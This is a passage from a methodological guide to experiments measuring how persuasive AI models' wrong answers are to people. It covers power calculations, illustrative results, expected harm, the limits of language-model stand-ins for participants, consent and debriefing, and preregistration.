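The α terms are the random effects for people and questions from the original equation. The γ term lets the gap between the models vary by photograph. A fuller version would let the effect of right advice vary in the same way. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains why both people and questions need random effects. The researcher could have chosen other photographs, and the conclusion should hold for those too.

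The regression gives more weight to large gaps between the advice and the initial answer. As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out, a simple version of it is an average of WOAs weighted by the square of that gap. A crowd photograph with advice 1,000 people away from the initial answer would therefore count 400 times as much as a jar with advice 50 coins away. To avoid this, the researcher should express every answer as a percentage of the true number. The same paper also checks its result by reporting ordinary WOAs, after dropping small gaps and truncating the scores.

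### How many people the study needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a WOA of 0.55 for one model's wrong answers against 0.45 for the other's. If individual WOAs have a standard deviation of 0.4, the number of independent responses per group is:

n = 2 × 0.4² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference.

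The responses aren't independent, though, because each person gives ten responses to wrong advice and some people follow advice more than others. If two responses from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group then needs about 703 responses, or 71 people.

Each additional question put to the same person adds less information. With this correlation, ten responses from one person are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. *Power contours* (2019) describes how to choose the cheapest combination of people and responses per person when recruiting each person has a fixed cost, expressed as a number of extra responses. By that method, ten responses per person is best if recruiting someone costs as much as 25 extra responses.

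Variation among the photographs raises the number again. Model B might have a brilliant but wrong explanation for one jar and a clumsy one for another. Everyone who sees the first jar reads the same brilliant explanation, so recruiting more people doesn't average out this quirk. If s is the standard deviation of the gap between the models from one photograph to the next, then:

variance of the estimated gap = 0.0896 / (people per group) + s² / (number of photographs)

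Only the first term shrinks as more people take part. For 80% power, the total must be no more than about 0.00127, which gives these group sizes:

| Variation in the gap (s) | 20 photographs | 40 photographs | 80 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 people | 71 | 71 |
| 0.10 | 116 | 88 | 78 |
| 0.15 | about 600 | 126 | 91 |
| 0.20 | impossible | 327 | 116 |

With 20 photographs and a variation of 0.20, no number of people is enough. Extra photographs are much cheaper than extra people, so the illustration uses 80 photographs and 600 people, 100 in each of the six groups. A pilot study should estimate the standard deviation, the correlation and the variation among photographs, which are all guesses here. The researcher can then simulate complete experiments to check the power. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) checked its own formula this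 way for designs in which everyone answers the same questions. The simulated power was 88 to 90%, close to the predicted 90%.

### Invented results

Suppose the regression gives these weights:

| | Model A, wrong | Model A, right | Model B, wrong | Model B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice (message hidden) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bare answer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Explanation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

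The main coefficient, β₂, is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.17. Model B's wrong answers are therefore more persuasive than model A's when people see them with explanations.

The truth advantage is 0.15 for model A and 0.09 for model B, so β₅ is −0.06. People who saw no advice also moved 0.03 further toward the right answers than toward the wrong ones. Subtracting this leaves a truth advantage of 0.12 for model A and 0.06 for model B. Model A's explanations add 0.26 to the weight on its right answers and 0.15 to the weight on its wrong ones. Model B's explanations are almost as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones, adding 0.29 to the weight on right answers and 0.23 to the weight on wrong ones.

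Model B's explanations may be what makes its errors more persuasive, but this experiment can't confirm it. The gap between the models is 0.10 with explanations and 0.02 with bare numbers, so β₈ is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. This estimate compares four groups instead of two, which doubles the part of the variance that comes from people. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.01, so the numbers the models give could still account for the whole gap. Detecting an interaction of this size would take about 220 people per group, even if the gap didn't vary among photographs. A researcher who cares most about the explanations should therefore base the sample size on β₈ instead of β₂.

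### From persuasive errors to expected harm

The experiment made half the advice wrong, so its results have to be combined with how often each model is wrong in ordinary use:

expected harm per question = error rate × weight on wrong answers × average distance to the wrong answer

The weight should exclude the 0.02 that people moved without seeing any advice, which leaves 0.43 for model A and 0.53 for model B. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of ordinary questions and model B on 6%:

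| | Error rate | Weight | Error rate × weight | Average distance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 40% of true number | 1.7% |
| Model B | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.032 | 60% of true number | 1.9% |

Model B's errors are more persuasive, but they are rare enough that the product of error rate and weight is lower for B. It would stay lower until B's error rate reached about 8.1%. But B's errors are also larger, so when the calculation includes distance, B moves people's answers slightly further from the true number, by an average of 1.9% of that number per question.

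Multiplying the average error rate by the average weight can understate harm if a model is most persuasive on the topics where it errs most. Suppose half of model B's questions are about jars, where it errs 2% of the time and its errors get a weight of 0.30, and half are about crowds, where the figures are 10% and 0.76. The average error rate is still 6% and the average weight is 0.53, which gives 0.032. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.76 = 0.041. The researcher should therefore calculate the harm for each topic, weight it by the topic's share of the questions, and add up the results.

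The formula also assumes that any movement toward a wrong answer does harm, but some wrong advice moves people closer to the truth. Where the data allow, it is better to replace the last two factors with the measured increase in people's error. An extra 2% of error matters more in a drug dose than in a guess about a jar of coins, so comparing topics requires judging how much harm each mistake does.

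### Using language models in place of people

Language models don't revise their answers the way people do, so a model would be a poor substitute for the 600 participants, even though it would make the study almost free. The researcher would ask the model for an estimate, show it the advice and ask again.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered. When the advice contradicted its first choice, Gemma switched 39% of the time if that choice was still visible and 85% of the time if the researchers had hidden it. With its choice hidden, it also lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the stated accuracy of the advice justified. People, by contrast, usually give advice too little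 weight.

The measured effect of an explanation can also depend on where the advice appears in the prompt. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly, along with a note naming a wrong option. Adding a false argument to the note raised the model's error rate by about 53 percentage points when the note came before the question, but by only about 19 when it came after the options. But in an earlier study, *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024), advice with an explanation swayed three older models less than advice without one. Changing the stand-in or the prompt could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about explanations.

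A stand-in may also share the advisor's mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) tested 12 models and found that they adopted a wrong answer more readily if they were already likely to give it. If the stand-in and model A come from the same developer, A's errors could seem more persuasive only because the stand-in tends to make them too. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used the same model to defend the truth, argue for a falsehood and judge between them, which makes its results especially hard to apply to people. Some of the models that Kawada and Kellis tested also adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

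Direct comparisons also suggest that language models are poor substitutes for people in these experiments. In the earlier experiment *Rel-A.I.*, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same questions to language models. When an answer about college mathematics began with a doubtful phrase, people relied on it 15% of the time, while the model Phi 3.5 did so 83% of the time. In a second test with other models, the most accurate model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no variation would have given an error of only 4.6. None of these models had more than 72 billion parameters, so the leading commercial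 models might do better.

A newer model did not do much better on a related task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on which ChangeMyView replies had changed the original poster's mind. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18, with GPT-5.5 the highest. Assertive language made replies more persuasive to people but not to the models, so the models would be poor stand-ins for people in a study of stated confidence. The models' answers were also closer to one another's than to people's, so averaging several models wouldn't remove the bias.

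The most serious problem for this design is that the choice of stand-in for the person being persuaded can change which advisor seems more persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a program that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The program ranked second of six when the stand-in was an ordinary language model, and first when that model also had an outline of related beliefs. It ranked last when the stand-in was a simulator that calculated how each argument should change a set of beliefs. The third ranking is much more plausible, but only an experiment with people could show whether it orders the five real models correctly.

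### What human validation requires

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using simulated participants to explore ideas and using them to draw conclusions. Exploration requires little validation. For example, a researcher could use the method in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), reading the models' reasoning for signs that different groups might interpret a question differently, to find confusing photographs or instructions before paying human participants.

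Reproducing some known results isn't enough to justify drawing conclusions. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Published experiments may also be in a model's training data, so a fair test needs new questions.

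The stand-in also has to estimate the difference between advisors accurately. Suppose people give model B's errors 0.10 more weight than model A's, but the stand-in underestimates the weight for A by 0.05 and overestimates the weight for B by 0.05. Its average estimate is exactly right, but its estimate of the gap is 0.20, twice the true value. A researcher who has validated the stand-in with one advisor therefore can't assume that it works for another.

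A safer approach is to keep some human participants and use their answers to correct the simulated ones. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) discusses a method of this kind, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose stand-ins judge 400 new photographs and give a gap of 0.22 between the models. On the original 80 photographs, the stand-ins give a gap of 0.20 and people give 0.10:

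corrected gap = 0.22 + (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.12

The correction removes the average bias of the simulated responses, provided the 80 photographs are a random sample of the whole set. The better the simulated responses predict the human ones, the fewer participants are needed. If the correlation between them is r, even unlimited simulated responses can reduce the number of human responses needed by at most a fraction r², which is 9% if r is 0.3 and 64% if r is 0.8. The human participants also have to go through the full procedure with the same two advisors, because their reactions to other models wouldn't reveal the bias in the simulated responses.

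### Consent, deception and debriefing

An experiment on persuasive errors leaves some people believing false things, at least for a while. Moore and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board, warned participants about contentious topics and let them stop at any time. The researchers revealed only afterwards that participants had been talking to a language model.

The illustrative design needs less deception because the advice comes from AI models and the wrong answers are mistakes they actually made. The researcher doesn't tell participants that half the advice is wrong, since knowing this would change how much they trust it. The consent form can still truthfully say that some answers may be wrong and that the researcher selected the answers for the study.

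In the debriefing, the researcher should tell people how much of the advice was wrong, give the correct answer to every question they saw and point out the mistake in each wrong explanation. People who leave early need this information too, so every page should link to it. The researcher can ask about one or two photographs again at the end to check that the corrections worked. A lasting mistake about a drug dose could do harm, unlike one about a jar of coins, so medical questions should use invented drugs. Otherwise, the researcher should correct each answer immediately and accept that the feedback will change how people treat later advice.

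### Preregistration

The regression has 11 coefficients besides β₀. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The researcher should therefore preregister β₂ as the main result before collecting data, along with the sample size, the definition of a wrong answer, the treatment of extreme scores, and the exact models and prompts.

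Mishra and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, design and analysis. One hypothesis was that showing the AI's separate assessments would help people rely on it appropriately, and they reported that the result fell just short of significance. Without a preregistration, they could easily have switched to another measure or excluded a few participants until the result became significant.

### Comparing models over time

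Developers replace models quickly, so the evaluation's scores have to remain comparable over time, which is difficult partly because people change too. Suppose model A's wrong answers get a weight of 0.45 this year, and a new model C's also get 0.45 in two years. People may have become more suspicious of AI in the meantime. If model A's saved messages get only 0.38 when retested alongside C's, C's errors are more persuasive than A's by 0.07, even though the two original scores were identical.

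Every new round of the experiment should include a group that sees the messages from earlier rounds in their original wording. The researcher has to save these messages from the start, because companies retire models. This works for fixed explanations but not for live conversations, since a retired model can't answer new objections.

The researcher should also keep the question bank private and replace part of it each time, because a new model may have seen published photographs and their answers in training. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using a new but comparable sample of questions when repeating an experiment, and often a larger one. Keeping half of the old photographs would show whether the new ones are harder. If people give the old model's saved messages a weight of 0.38 on the old photographs and its new messages a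 weight of 0.48 on the new ones, the change of questions has added 0.10.

Collecting those new messages requires access to the old model, so the researcher should prepare spare photographs and messages while it is still available. Models will also make fewer natural errors on any set of questions as they improve, so the researcher should compare successive models only on photographs that both models sometimes get wrong, and report how many of these remain. If only ten of the 80 remain, the comparison of persuasiveness is too imprecise to be useful, but the lower error rate still reduces the expected harm.
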